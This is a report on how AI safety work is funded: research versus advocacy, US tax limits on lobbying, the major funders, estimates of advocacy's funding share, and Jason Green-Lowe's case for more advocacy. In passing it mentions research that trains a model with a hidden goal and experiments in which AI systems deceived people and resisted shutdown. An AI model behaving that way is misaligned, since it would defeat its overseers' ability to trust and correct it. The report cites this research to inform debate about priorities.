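# Funding for advocacy and for technical research in AI safety, and whether funders' preferences reinforce themselves

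## The kinds of work and who pays for them

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether from misuse or from developers losing control of their systems. AI companies do some of this work. Most of the rest happens at non-profits and universities, and the non-profits depend largely on grants from a small number of wealthy donors. These donors have to choose between funding research on AI systems, research on policy, and efforts to persuade lawmakers and the public. Critics think too little goes to persuasion. Some add that this pattern sustains itself because people propose projects they expect funders to like.

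### Research, policy work and advocacy

Technical research aims to make AI systems safer by working on the systems themselves, and most of it is experimental. For example, researchers train a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then test whether a second team can discover it. Theoretical research is mathematical or conceptual work on what a safe AI system would be, without ties to present systems. An example is a proof of the conditions under which a system that maximises some objective would let its operators switch it off.

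Governance researchers study which rules and institutions for AI would be good, and publish papers and reports. For example, they might compare licensing AI developers with holding them liable for the harm they cause. Applied policy work turns a policy idea into something an official can use. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025 for lack of money, did this when it drafted model bills on whistleblower protection and cybersecurity.

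Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade decision-makers to support it. Direct advocacy, which includes lobbying, means persuading officials in person. By their own count, CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. Grassroots advocacy means getting members of the public to press officials. PauseAI US, for example, runs local workshops where people contact their representatives. It wants a global treaty against building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities until someone knows how to keep such AI safe.

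Public engagement addresses the general public, with or without a policy demand. One example is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop over a few years. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 careers guide from 80,000 Hours, places the scenario among the field's most influential grant-supported work. Field-building, which brings people into the field through fellowships, courses and events, can serve any of these purposes.

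The categories overlap in practice. CAIP held briefings for congressional staff on subjects such as cybersecurity and the workforce, and at each one it released a report that summarized existing research and discussed policies. The report writers did the same work as governance researchers, and some of them rarely met a staffer. But the reports were meant to present an argument to Congress, so they could be classified as governance research by task or direct advocacy by purpose.

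US tax law makes a different distinction, between lobbying and other advocacy. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal guide for Congress, explains that lobbying means contacting legislators about legislation, or urging the public to do so, and advocating for or against it. Nonpartisan analysis generally falls outside that definition, so a briefing report can be advocacy in the ordinary sense without involving lobbying. But an article that urges the public to react to a general policy position may count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

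A technical standard written for a regulator is just as hard to classify. Suppose engineers devise a test for dangerous capabilities and a regulator adopts it as the way for companies to show compliance. The engineers used technical research skills to produce applied policy work, and if they pressed the regulator to adopt the test, they also did advocacy. According to Chung, contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation is generally not lobbying either, so a lobbying total may include none of their spending.

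This middle ground, work that is neither a published paper nor a public campaign, is large. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, credits most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to people who worked for years behind the scenes, and only a small part to public argument. His examples include the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and export controls on chips. He is defending his own organisation's grants, so his ranking deserves some caution, but the examples still show how much this kind of work influences policy.

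Estimates of how much goes to advocacy differ largely because they count it differently. For example, a group of ten might have six people who write reports and four who meet officials. Classifying the staff by job would make the group 60% research, while classifying the organisation as a whole would make it all advocacy. Counting only lobbying as the law defines it might put advocacy at a tenth of the group's budget.

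### What US tax law allows

Most US groups in the field take one of two legal forms under the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and may take part in election campaigns so long as that is not its primary activity. Gifts to it are generally not deductible as charitable contributions, according to the IRS's *Donations to Section 501(c)(4) organizations*. Some groups run one of each, such as the Center for AI Safety, a research charity with a 501(c)(4) sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

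Donors can also fund election spending through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Political committees have to report their donors, while a 501(c)(4) generally does not have to name its donors publicly. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* gives this relative anonymity as one possible reason 501(c)(4)s have become more active in campaigns.

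The phrase "substantial part" has no numerical definition, but a public charity, meaning one with many sources of support, can elect a numerical test instead. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million a year. Grassroots lobbying can take up at most a quarter of that allowance, or $250,000 at the ceiling. A charity that spends $2 million a year could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which at most $62,500 could be grassroots. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling when its annual spending reaches $17 million, so one with a budget of $100 million can spend only 1% of it on lobbying. Charities pay a 25% tax on anything above the limits, and a charity that normally exceeds either limit by more than half loses its exemption. Chung cites a 2012 finding that fewer than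 2% of eligible charities had made the election.

Private foundations, which draw their money from one or a few sources, cannot elect the numerical test and face stricter rules on political activity. Many avoid 501(c)(4)s because a contribution to a group that lobbies can itself count as lobbying by the foundation. Donor-advised funds are a second obstacle. Donors pay into an account at a sponsoring charity, take the tax deduction at that point, and recommend grants later. Because the sponsor is a 501(c)(3) and the donor has already taken the deduction, sponsors commonly allow grants only to other charities. Many corporate programmes that match employees' gifts have the same restriction.

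People who raise money for advocacy sometimes claim that these rules close off about 38% of US giving. The arithmetic is roughly right. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) attributes $117.15 billion of that total to foundations and $43.67 billion to corporations. Donor-advised funds paid out $64.89 billion in 2024, according to an industry report quoted in TaxProf Blog's *The DAF Boom, in Political Context*. The sum of the three equals just under 37% of the 2025 total.

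"Closed off" is too strong. The sum counts a little money twice, because payments into donor-advised funds already count as individual giving and some foundations route grants through those funds. Corporations can also give to 501(c)(4)s, and under IRS rules they can deduct the payments as ordinary and necessary business expenses, with exceptions for lobbying and politics. Leaving corporations out brings the figure to about 29%. Foundations sometimes fund 501(c)(4)s too, as Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, has done with Americans for Responsible Innovation.

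A donor-advised fund can still support advocacy by giving to charities that lobby within their limits. Two researchers quoted by TaxProf Blog found that nearly 6% of payments from these funds went to charities that lobby or have campaigning affiliates, compared with 3.6% of payments from other sources. Around a third of US charitable giving appears to pass through channels that usually exclude 501(c)(4)s. That national share is a poor guide to AI safety, where a handful of donors supply most of the money and the effect depends on how they hold their wealth.

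### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through Good Ventures, which Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* names as its main funder. Staff find most grants through their own research and also run open calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* argues for concentrating on worst-case risks on the grounds that companies have weak commercial reasons to pay for preventing them. Good Ventures limits what the staff can fund, and has stopped funding some of the causes they worked on, according to 80,000 Hours, whose own main funder is Coefficient.

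Coefficient Giving also advises other donors. It tells prospective donors that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their income to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more dollar.

The other funders differ a good deal in whose money they handle and how they pick.

- Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. It also runs funds of its own, and it finds most projects itself, with an occasional call for proposals.
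- Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit that gives from its own assets and also makes for-profit investments. It seeks out most of its grantees and leaves most unsolicited proposals unanswered.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Groups apply, and a set of part-time recommenders evaluates them.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors. Part-time managers choose among applications, mostly from individuals and new projects that need between $5,000 and $200,000. In April 2026 it was looking for new leadership.
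- The Future of Life Institute owes most of its wealth to a gift from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. It makes grants, partly through open competitions, and does advocacy of its own, for which it has a 501(c)(4).
- The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that holds a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. It gives within themes it has set, and its AI programme, under the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.
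- Schmidt Sciences spends the money of Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. It invites proposals for scientific research, chiefly from academics.
- Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, spend public money on their own researchers and on outside research that they select through calls for proposals.

### Passive and active grant-making

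How a project reaches a funder matters as much as who the funder is. *Challenges of Passive Funding* (Karnofsky, 2013), written while the future Open Philanthropy was still a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes passive from active funders. A passive funder chooses among proposals that others bring, while an active funder helps to work out a strategy, or leads that work, and then finds partners to carry it out.

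Karnofsky's instinct was to be as passive a funder as possible, because organisations in a field usually know it better than a funder does and people work harder on a plan they believe in. Big foundations were more active. The Gates Foundation, for example, had helped create several of its major grantees, including the vaccine alliance GAVI. When GiveWell asked large charities for their best unfunded projects, the charities had no detailed plans ready, because they wrote such plans for particular funders.

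*Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2015) describes a spectrum from passive to active funders. Ashoka, which backs social entrepreneurs with their own ideas, is near the passive end, while the Kaiser Family Foundation, which switched from making grants to running its own programmes, is at the active end. Karnofsky thought a funder with an overview of a whole field was well placed to notice when an organisation that should exist didn't. He also worried that groups eager for money might act against their own interests when an opinionated funder pushed them.

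In AI safety, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are closer to the passive end, and Coefficient Giving and Macroscopic are closer to the active end. A call for proposals falls in between, because the funder chooses the subject and applicants propose the projects. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a January 2026 deadline, asked for a short expression of interest that should take less than an hour to write. It offered grants of typically $200,000 to $2 million a year.

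80,000 Hours describes a case in which the funder was more active. Julian Hazell, then a grant-maker at Coefficient, noticed that training programmes had a good record in the field and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered one, and it decided to go ahead because of his advice and the grant.

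A passive funder that receives few good advocacy proposals will make few advocacy grants, whatever its own preferences. An active funder has less reason to make so few, since its staff could look for a founder. But looking takes time, and 80,000 Hours reports that staff at the major funders are already short of it. What they find will also depend heavily on which people and kinds of work they already know.

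## How money and staff are divided between research and advocacy

Nobody publishes full accounts for AI safety as a field, so every figure for the split between research and advocacy is an estimate. Some people have counted staff and others have added up grants. A headcount shows how many people do each kind of work but not what it costs. Grant totals show what donors pay for, but only where donors disclose it, and one large grant can distort a whole year's total.

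### The three-to-one staff ratio

Advocates often say there are three governance researchers for every advocate. The ratio comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who published it in 2025, when CAIP, the group he ran, was running out of money. He argued for moving money into advocacy in a series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, and estimated in the third that AI governance in the United States employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He expected some errors and put the true ratio between three and four.

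Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and classified people by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers according to what their staff did, and operations and fundraising staff according to the organisation's overall mix of researchers and advocates. He counted anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance as half a person.

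He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone at an organisation devoted to field-building, recruitment, fundraising or conferences. He also left out people who thought AI companies should be free to decide everything for themselves. The ratio therefore covers only people who work on AI governance and favour at least some of it. It does not compare advocacy with technical research, although people sometimes quote it as if it did.

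Some of these choices change the ratio considerably. Green-Lowe excluded the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and most researchers based in Britain, including 64 at three groups whose work he thought relevant to US policy. Adding those 86 people would raise the ratio to about 5.2, though 20 of them work at Apollo Research, which mainly tests AI systems and arguably belongs with technical research. He also excluded CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1.

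Classifying staff by job title is a bigger problem, since CAIP's report writers, for example, would count as researchers. Green-Lowe tried to correct for researchers who also do advocacy. He assumed that they spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as full-time advocates, which gave roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one. But he had no survey of working time to support the 10%. If researchers spent a quarter of their time on advocacy and were as effective per hour as full-time advocates, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 to one.

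Outsiders can't easily check the count, because Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people and organisations. Several groups prefer to keep a low profile, and he offered the list only to people with a specific reason to see it.

A broader count from September 2025 covers the field worldwide and includes technical research. It lists 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. The compiler found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and gave each organisation a single label. The nine labelled "advocacy" employ 79 people, or 16% of the non-technical staff and 7% of the whole field.

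This count has many errors too. It lists Apart Research, a technical group, twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It leaves out Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has one of the largest advocacy teams in Washington. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. Someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of them worked on anything specific to advanced AI. The 7% could easily be 5% or 10%, but corrections of this size seem unlikely to make advocacy a large part of the field.

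### The estimate that 2.5% of funding goes to advocacy

In September 2025, after CAIP had closed, a former employee tried to estimate the split in money. They searched the main funders' public grant lists for direct advocacy, meaning the kind of work that 501(c)(4) organisations do. Coefficient Giving listed one such grant, to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several groups, including CAIP and Encode, which works on state and federal AI bills. The Future of Life Institute had recently funded Encode. The Long-Term Future Fund and Longview listed none, although Longview doesn't publish most of its grants.

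The former employee did not do a full calculation, but concluded that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. They thought the real share was almost certainly higher, because funders leave some grants off their lists and individual donors don't appear on them. They were 90% confident that it was between 1% and 15%. An unnamed person familiar with the field's funding suggested 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%. That would be $20 million a year if total AI safety spending is $800 million, which is also a guess.

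The $20 million figure is the product of two guesses, one for total spending and one for a share of it. The former employee thought total spending could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. Multiplying the lowest share by the lowest total gives $4 million, and multiplying the highest share by the highest total gives $300 million.

The $800 million figure looks high if it covers only philanthropy. In 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building, and Longview directed a little over $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has typically given $30 million to $40 million a year. With the Long-Term Future Fund's usual $6 million, the total is about $450 million. Coefficient's policy grants, Macroscopic's grants and government money would add to this, but it is unclear how much. If the true total was $500 million, 2.5% of it would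 be $12.5 million.

Green-Lowe's count of 56 advocates allows a rough check. If each advocate cost between $250,000 and $400,000 a year, including office space and other overheads, the total would be $14 million to $22 million. The count covers only the United States and the cost per person is an assumption, but the result makes $20 million plausible. A figure above $100 million would require nearly $2 million per advocate, unless much of the money went to advertising or to groups abroad.

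Both estimates came from people who had worked for an advocacy group that failed to raise enough money and who argued that funders should spend more on advocacy, so their assumptions need close scrutiny. However, Green-Lowe's decision to leave out Epoch AI weakened his own case, and the former employee gave a range that included a share six times the best guess. The 2.5% figure is evidence that direct advocacy received a small part of the money in 2025, but it is too imprecise to show whether the share was 2% or 6%.

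### Coefficient Giving's totals

Coefficient Giving is much larger than other funders, so its figures matter most. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives separate figures for technical AI safety funding, which rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. If these figures use the same categories as the larger totals of $168 million and $351 million, technical safety made up 27% of the total in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The rest, $122 million and then $194 million, went to security and field-building rather than research.

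The totals appear to exclude most policy grants. Their description lists technical safety, security and field-building but not policy, and Coefficient Giving has a separate team for AI governance and policy. The boundary isn't completely clear, because Coefficient Giving's examples of its expanded AI grant-making include a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI that Luke Muehlhauser and one other person recommended. Muehlhauser ran the US policy portfolio as part of his governance team until Coefficient Giving put it under Caleb Watney. If the totals include the Epoch grant, they may also include some other grants from the governance team.

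Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish a yearly total for policy. The closest figure comes from a job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, in which Coefficient expects each new grant-maker on its US policy team to allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year", and sometimes substantially more. For illustration, four grant-makers allocating $25 million each would allocate $100 million a year. The advertisement describes what Coefficient hopes a new team will do, not what it has spent, and the money would support institutions and cross-party coalitions as well as any advocacy.

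The $1 billion also measures commitments, some of the largest of which will pay for several years of work. The Epoch grant covers three years, and Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to get more than $70 million over two. Forecasts for the year have also changed quickly. In March 2026 the Coefficient Giving letter warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might put their time into creating organisations that could absorb more money later. A recruitment notice from Coefficient Giving put 2026 grants at around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together, whereas the more recent figure is over $1 billion for AI alone, excluding policy.

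### Governance and technical grants over time

The longest record of governance grants comes from a dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, from 2005 to the middle of 2026. Its compiler recorded individual grants, organisations founded, publications and public statements, with a primary source for each. The grants for governance grew quickly after 2018:

| Year | Governance grants in the dataset |
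|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million |

Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, calculated by the same method, so governance received 43% of the combined total. Funders appear to have moved a long way towards policy by then.

The growth looks smoother than it was because the series skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. That grant was three times the governance total for 2023. Counting it in full in 2019 would give governance funding an early peak followed by a fall, and spreading it over five years would add $11 million to each year through 2023. Either way, the 46-fold increase between 2018 and 2023 reflects the small starting figure more than a steady change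 in what funders wanted.

One grant distorts the technical figures in a similar way. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 figure was a single grant for general support of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving reached $81.7 million in 2021, so the $46 million in 2024 was a fall and the $157 million in 2025 was a new high, assuming the older figures use roughly the same definition of technical safety.

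The governance category is also a poor measure of advocacy funding, since it includes think tanks and academic institutes that may never lobby legislators. The largest category in the dataset is field-building, which accounts for $326 million of about $764 million in itemised grants, partly because the compiler included some large government programmes in it, such as the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Since field-building can support either research or advocacy, the dataset doesn't show how that money is divided between them.

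### Advocacy's share in 2026

The 2.5% estimate predates the growth in Coefficient's grants and the large sums that groups favouring AI regulation have put into the 2026 US midterm elections. No one seems to have published an updated share, but the available figures are enough for a rough estimate.

Actual and expected funding from five funders adds up to about $1.6 billion. Coefficient expects to commit at least $1 billion. Longview says the amount it has moved to AI risk reduction since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That is an increase of $177 million in half a year, or about $350 million for the full year if the second half matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced about $130 million in grants by the summer, though not all of it may count as AI safety. Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million, some of it to causes other than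 AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

A cautious estimate of the total is $1.3 billion. It assumes that Longview adds nothing in the second half of the year, half of the OpenAI Foundation's and Macroscopic's money goes to other things, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the least it has planned. A generous estimate is $2 billion, which allows for Coefficient's policy grants and government grants.

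The narrow definition of advocacy covers only lobbying by non-profits. The nearest available figure is the $20 million for direct advocacy in 2025, which is somewhat too broad because groups that lobby also do other things. Spending in 2026 would be $20 million if it didn't grow, $40 million if it doubled (the middle case), and nearly $60 million if it grew as fast as Coefficient's technical, security and field-building grants.

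The broad definition adds election spending. Groups favouring AI regulation have spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms, and this report assumes a range of $20 million to $90 million. Much of that money comes from outside the grant-making budgets above, so it must be added to the total as well.

| | Non-profit lobbying | Election spending | Total before election spending | Narrow share | Broad share |
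|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $20 million | $20 million | $2.0 billion | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Middle | $40 million | $50 million | $1.6 billion | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| High | $60 million | $90 million | $1.3 billion | 4.6% | 10.8% |

In the middle row, for example, $40 million divided by $1.6 billion is 2.5%. Adding $50 million to both gives $90 million divided by $1.65 billion, or 5.5%.

The narrow share in the middle row matches the 2025 estimate only because lobbying and the total both double, so it isn't independent support for that estimate. The low and high rows aren't the limits of what is possible, because they take the $20 million for 2025 as given, whereas 1% to 15% of $800 million would be $8 million to $120 million. Any error in the $20 million figure would fully affect the narrow share.

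Including election spending more than doubles the middle estimate of advocacy's share. If Coefficient's US policy grants totaled $100 million and all counted as advocacy, that estimate would double again, to about 11%.

Election spending peaks every two years and then mostly stops, while a lobbying group has to pay its staff every month. The broad share could therefore be high in 2026 even if advocacy groups have little money for permanent staff in 2027.

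### Unlisted grants and company spending

Published figures probably understate advocacy's share of funding, because some funders say they might not list grants for political advocacy. Suppose donors publish $500 million of grants, with 2% going to advocacy, and leave another $300 million unlisted, with 5% going to advocacy. Advocacy would then receive $25 million of the $800 million total, or 3.1%. If 10% of the unlisted money went to advocacy, its share of the total would be 5%. For that share to reach 15%, more than a third of the unlisted money would have to go to advocacy, which seems unlikely because much of it presumably pays for research, salaries and training.

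The companies' own safety research has the opposite effect. A 2023 estimate put spending on it at $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller British company. The estimate was based on guesses about the size of each safety team, multiplied by typical salaries and then doubled to cover other costs. Those numbers are now far too low. The September 2025 headcount includes 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and the Coefficient Giving letter says that safety staff at big AI companies could earn millions of dollars a year.

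At $2 million each, those 90 people would cost $180 million a year, excluding computing. Adding this to the middle case for 2026 would lower the narrow share from 2.5% to 2.2%. If larger teams and computing brought the companies' spending to $1 billion, the narrow share would be 1.5% and the broad share 3.4%. The companies don't seem to publish their safety spending, which would be hard for them to define because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

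Some of the companies' lobbying opposes the laws that advocacy groups want, so it makes little sense to count it as safety advocacy. But counting the companies' research while leaving out their lobbying would make the research side look larger. For the narrower question of how donors divide their money, it is simpler to leave the companies out.

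## The case for moving money into advocacy

Advocacy's small share of money and staff is a mistake only if spending more on it would reduce risk further. Green-Lowe's series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which also contains the three-to-one ratio, makes the fullest argument that it would. Green-Lowe wants the money to come from governance research. He does not object to technical research, because he expects companies to adopt affordable safety techniques soon after someone invents them.

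He argues that AI developers take dangerous risks because they profit from them, and that only political power can change this. In his view, researchers already know enough for lawmakers to act, but good policy ideas don't reach lawmakers unless someone promotes them. He concludes that the next dollar should go to advocacy. The claims about incentives and promotion are fairly strong. The claim that enough research exists is weaker, and the conclusion depends on an assumption about diminishing returns that he doesn't test.

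### Incentives and the choice of Congress

A company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and prestige, while everyone shares the harm if the model helps someone build a bioweapon. Green-Lowe thinks the people involved already understand this, so further study of the problem won't change how companies behave. He says carmakers sold cars without seat belts for similar reasons, even though society as a whole had no good economic reason to do without them.

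Companies seem to leave known safety measures unused. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a mid-2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, cites ratings of AI companies by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic scores highest, at 35%, while a company that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%.

The gap between 35% and 59% supports Green-Lowe's view of incentives but counts against his belief that good technical ideas spread on their own. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would still be 41 points short of full marks. Some of the missing practices may be well known but unpopular, and others may still need research.

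Green-Lowe chose to lobby Congress because he thought it was the only institution that could overrule multi-billion-dollar companies and make lasting rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not last beyond his presidency. Congress can override state laws, and states have little money to enforce them against large companies. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, compared with $20 million for the entire civil division of California's justice department. Voluntary standards are even weaker, because a single company that ignores them can release a dangerous system.

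CAIP's model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small federal office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release if it found an audit inadequate. Green-Lowe estimated the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry.

Congress is slow. Green-Lowe estimated, optimistically, that a bill that already had massive support in May 2025 might lead to working rules by October 2027. No AI safety bill had such support, and he thought building it might take three years, which would delay the rules until 2030.

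He treats this as a reason to start immediately. But rules that arrive in 2030 would be too late for a donor who expects dangerous AI by 2028, and that donor might do better to support a faster route. Companies may well need outside pressure, but it doesn't have to come from Congress, and states have moved sooner. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union was due to start enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI in August 2026.

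### How ideas reach lawmakers

Green-Lowe estimates that a congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about a given AI safety proposal. This is the time for one proposal, though people sometimes quote it as the time for AI as a whole. He imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for each. Each area contains about 20 topics, so AI, as one topic, gets 25 hours. If there are 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour, and interruptions take up at least half of it.

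These numbers are assumptions, and no staffer divides time so evenly. A proposal that interests a senator might get a week while most of the others get nothing. That makes promotion more important, because advocates have to get their proposal into the small group that receives attention. Green-Lowe says this usually takes a conversation, a short handout and some evidence that the bill could pass, since politicians don't want to waste effort on bills that are likely to fail.

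His own meetings suggest that many offices lack basic information. In December 2024 he met at least five that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. The CeSIA essay found something similar internationally. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance, about 7% raised concerns about losing control of AI, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or a comparable catastrophe. By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress, still only about 7% of the total, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can), up from a handful in early 2023.

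Unlike most useful safety techniques, policy ideas also have opponents. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. A commenter on the fourth post in his series objected that these lobbyists also work on issues like antitrust and privacy, and that the companies' lobbying teams for frontier AI are closer in size to those of the safety groups. Lobbyists from one firm had represented OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time. Green-Lowe replied that he had counted lobbyists to show that no AI bill could get through Congress unnoticed. The count is good enough for that purpose, but it greatly overstates how many people work against AI safety bills.

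### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe calls a policy "orphaned" if researchers have proposed it but nobody has worked out the details and taken it to the people who could adopt it. His fifth post lists eleven examples.

| Proposal | What Green-Lowe found missing in 2025 |
|---|---|
| A promise by AI companies to share extreme profits | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws |
| An antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on safety standards | A draft letter for the Justice Department to sign |
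| Strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm without proof of negligence | A bill for each state |
| Easier visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation, with safeguards against spying |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | The minimum cover, the exclusions and a sample policy |
| More federal grants for safety research | A sum, a list of programmes and a way to judge results |
| An international hotline for AI emergencies | Rules on who staffs it and what they can do |
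| Government monitoring of large groups of AI chips | Inspectors, penalties and cost estimates |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a justified technical limit |
| Compliance with the federal government's voluntary risk standards | Company pledges and a way to check them |
| Access to AI models for outside researchers | Minimum terms that companies must offer |

Chip monitoring is an example of the work needed to turn a research paper into a law. The aim is for a government to know who is training very powerful models, so that it can step in during an emergency. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* gives useful detail about how often inspectors would need to visit. Legislators would also need to know who the inspectors are, how to punish companies that refuse and who pays for changes to the chips.

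In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of passage. Green-Lowe supported the bill but thought it didn't make clear how verification would work. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what someone is using it for. He found no concrete estimates of how long the necessary hardware features would take to develop or what they would cost. The missing bill would cover inspections and penalties as well as location.

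Green-Lowe had drafted part of the policy, so it was not entirely orphaned. CAIP's model bill required the largest data centres to identify their customers, and wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.

At least two of the eleven policies have progressed since Green-Lowe wrote. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. In September 2026, according to Axios, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, similar to the proposed hotline. The bill is not yet law, and the announcement left open who will staff the channel, but both policies now have supporters in government. There is no sign that Green-Lowe's list led to either development.

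A long list of undrafted ideas isn't necessarily a failure. One commenter thought that researchers should propose far more policies than anyone drafts, since some will turn out to be impractical or harmful. Compulsory insurance, for instance, could make companies less careful because the insurer would pay for the damage. He considered only three of the eleven policies clearly good and important: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and chip monitoring. He also liked the profit-sharing promise but thought it less urgent.

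Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten ideas for each draft would be reasonable. He complained that people spend five or ten times as long on ideas as on drafting, even though having an idea should be the quick part.

### Whether the research is ready for lawmakers

Green-Lowe thinks abstract research was right for a new field but has now largely achieved its purpose. Experts understand why an AI system might pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and experiments have shown AI systems deceiving people and resisting shutdown. He concludes that some regulation is warranted whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2027 or 2047.

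He also calculates that if a human life is worth $1 million, a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion, a thousand times what he expects his bill to cost the industry each year. By this estimate, even a rough law would be worth passing. But the calculation doesn't show which law would provide that 0.1% chance, and a badly designed one might not help or might make matters worse.

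His own list of orphaned policies suggests that much of the research isn't detailed enough to base legislation on. CAIP's co-founder strongly supported compulsory insurance, but the group never settled on a satisfactory figure for how much cover a developer should have. A proposed ban on autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams seems to have taken its limit from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls, and someone would have to study small drones before putting a number in a treaty.

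Applied policy work like this requires research as well as drafting. CAIP learned from staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the agency didn't want to enforce AI safety rules, so the bill needed a new office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. A literature review would not have revealed that. Green-Lowe recommends a Federation of American Scientists paper on an early warning system for AI as a good model for researchers. The paper specifies the proposed office's budget, staff numbers and place in government, so a congressional lawyer could turn it into a bill.

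Green-Lowe ranks work by its distance from the decision that changes a company's incentives. Passing a law is at level 0, advocacy at level 1 and drafting at level 2, followed by commentary on policies and then general theory. He would put 10% or 20% of the field's people into drafting and most of the rest into advocacy. But if finished proposals are scarce, more advocates would soon be promoting the same few bills. His evidence supports moving money from general theory to drafting at least as strongly as moving it to lobbying.

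### Where an extra dollar does most good

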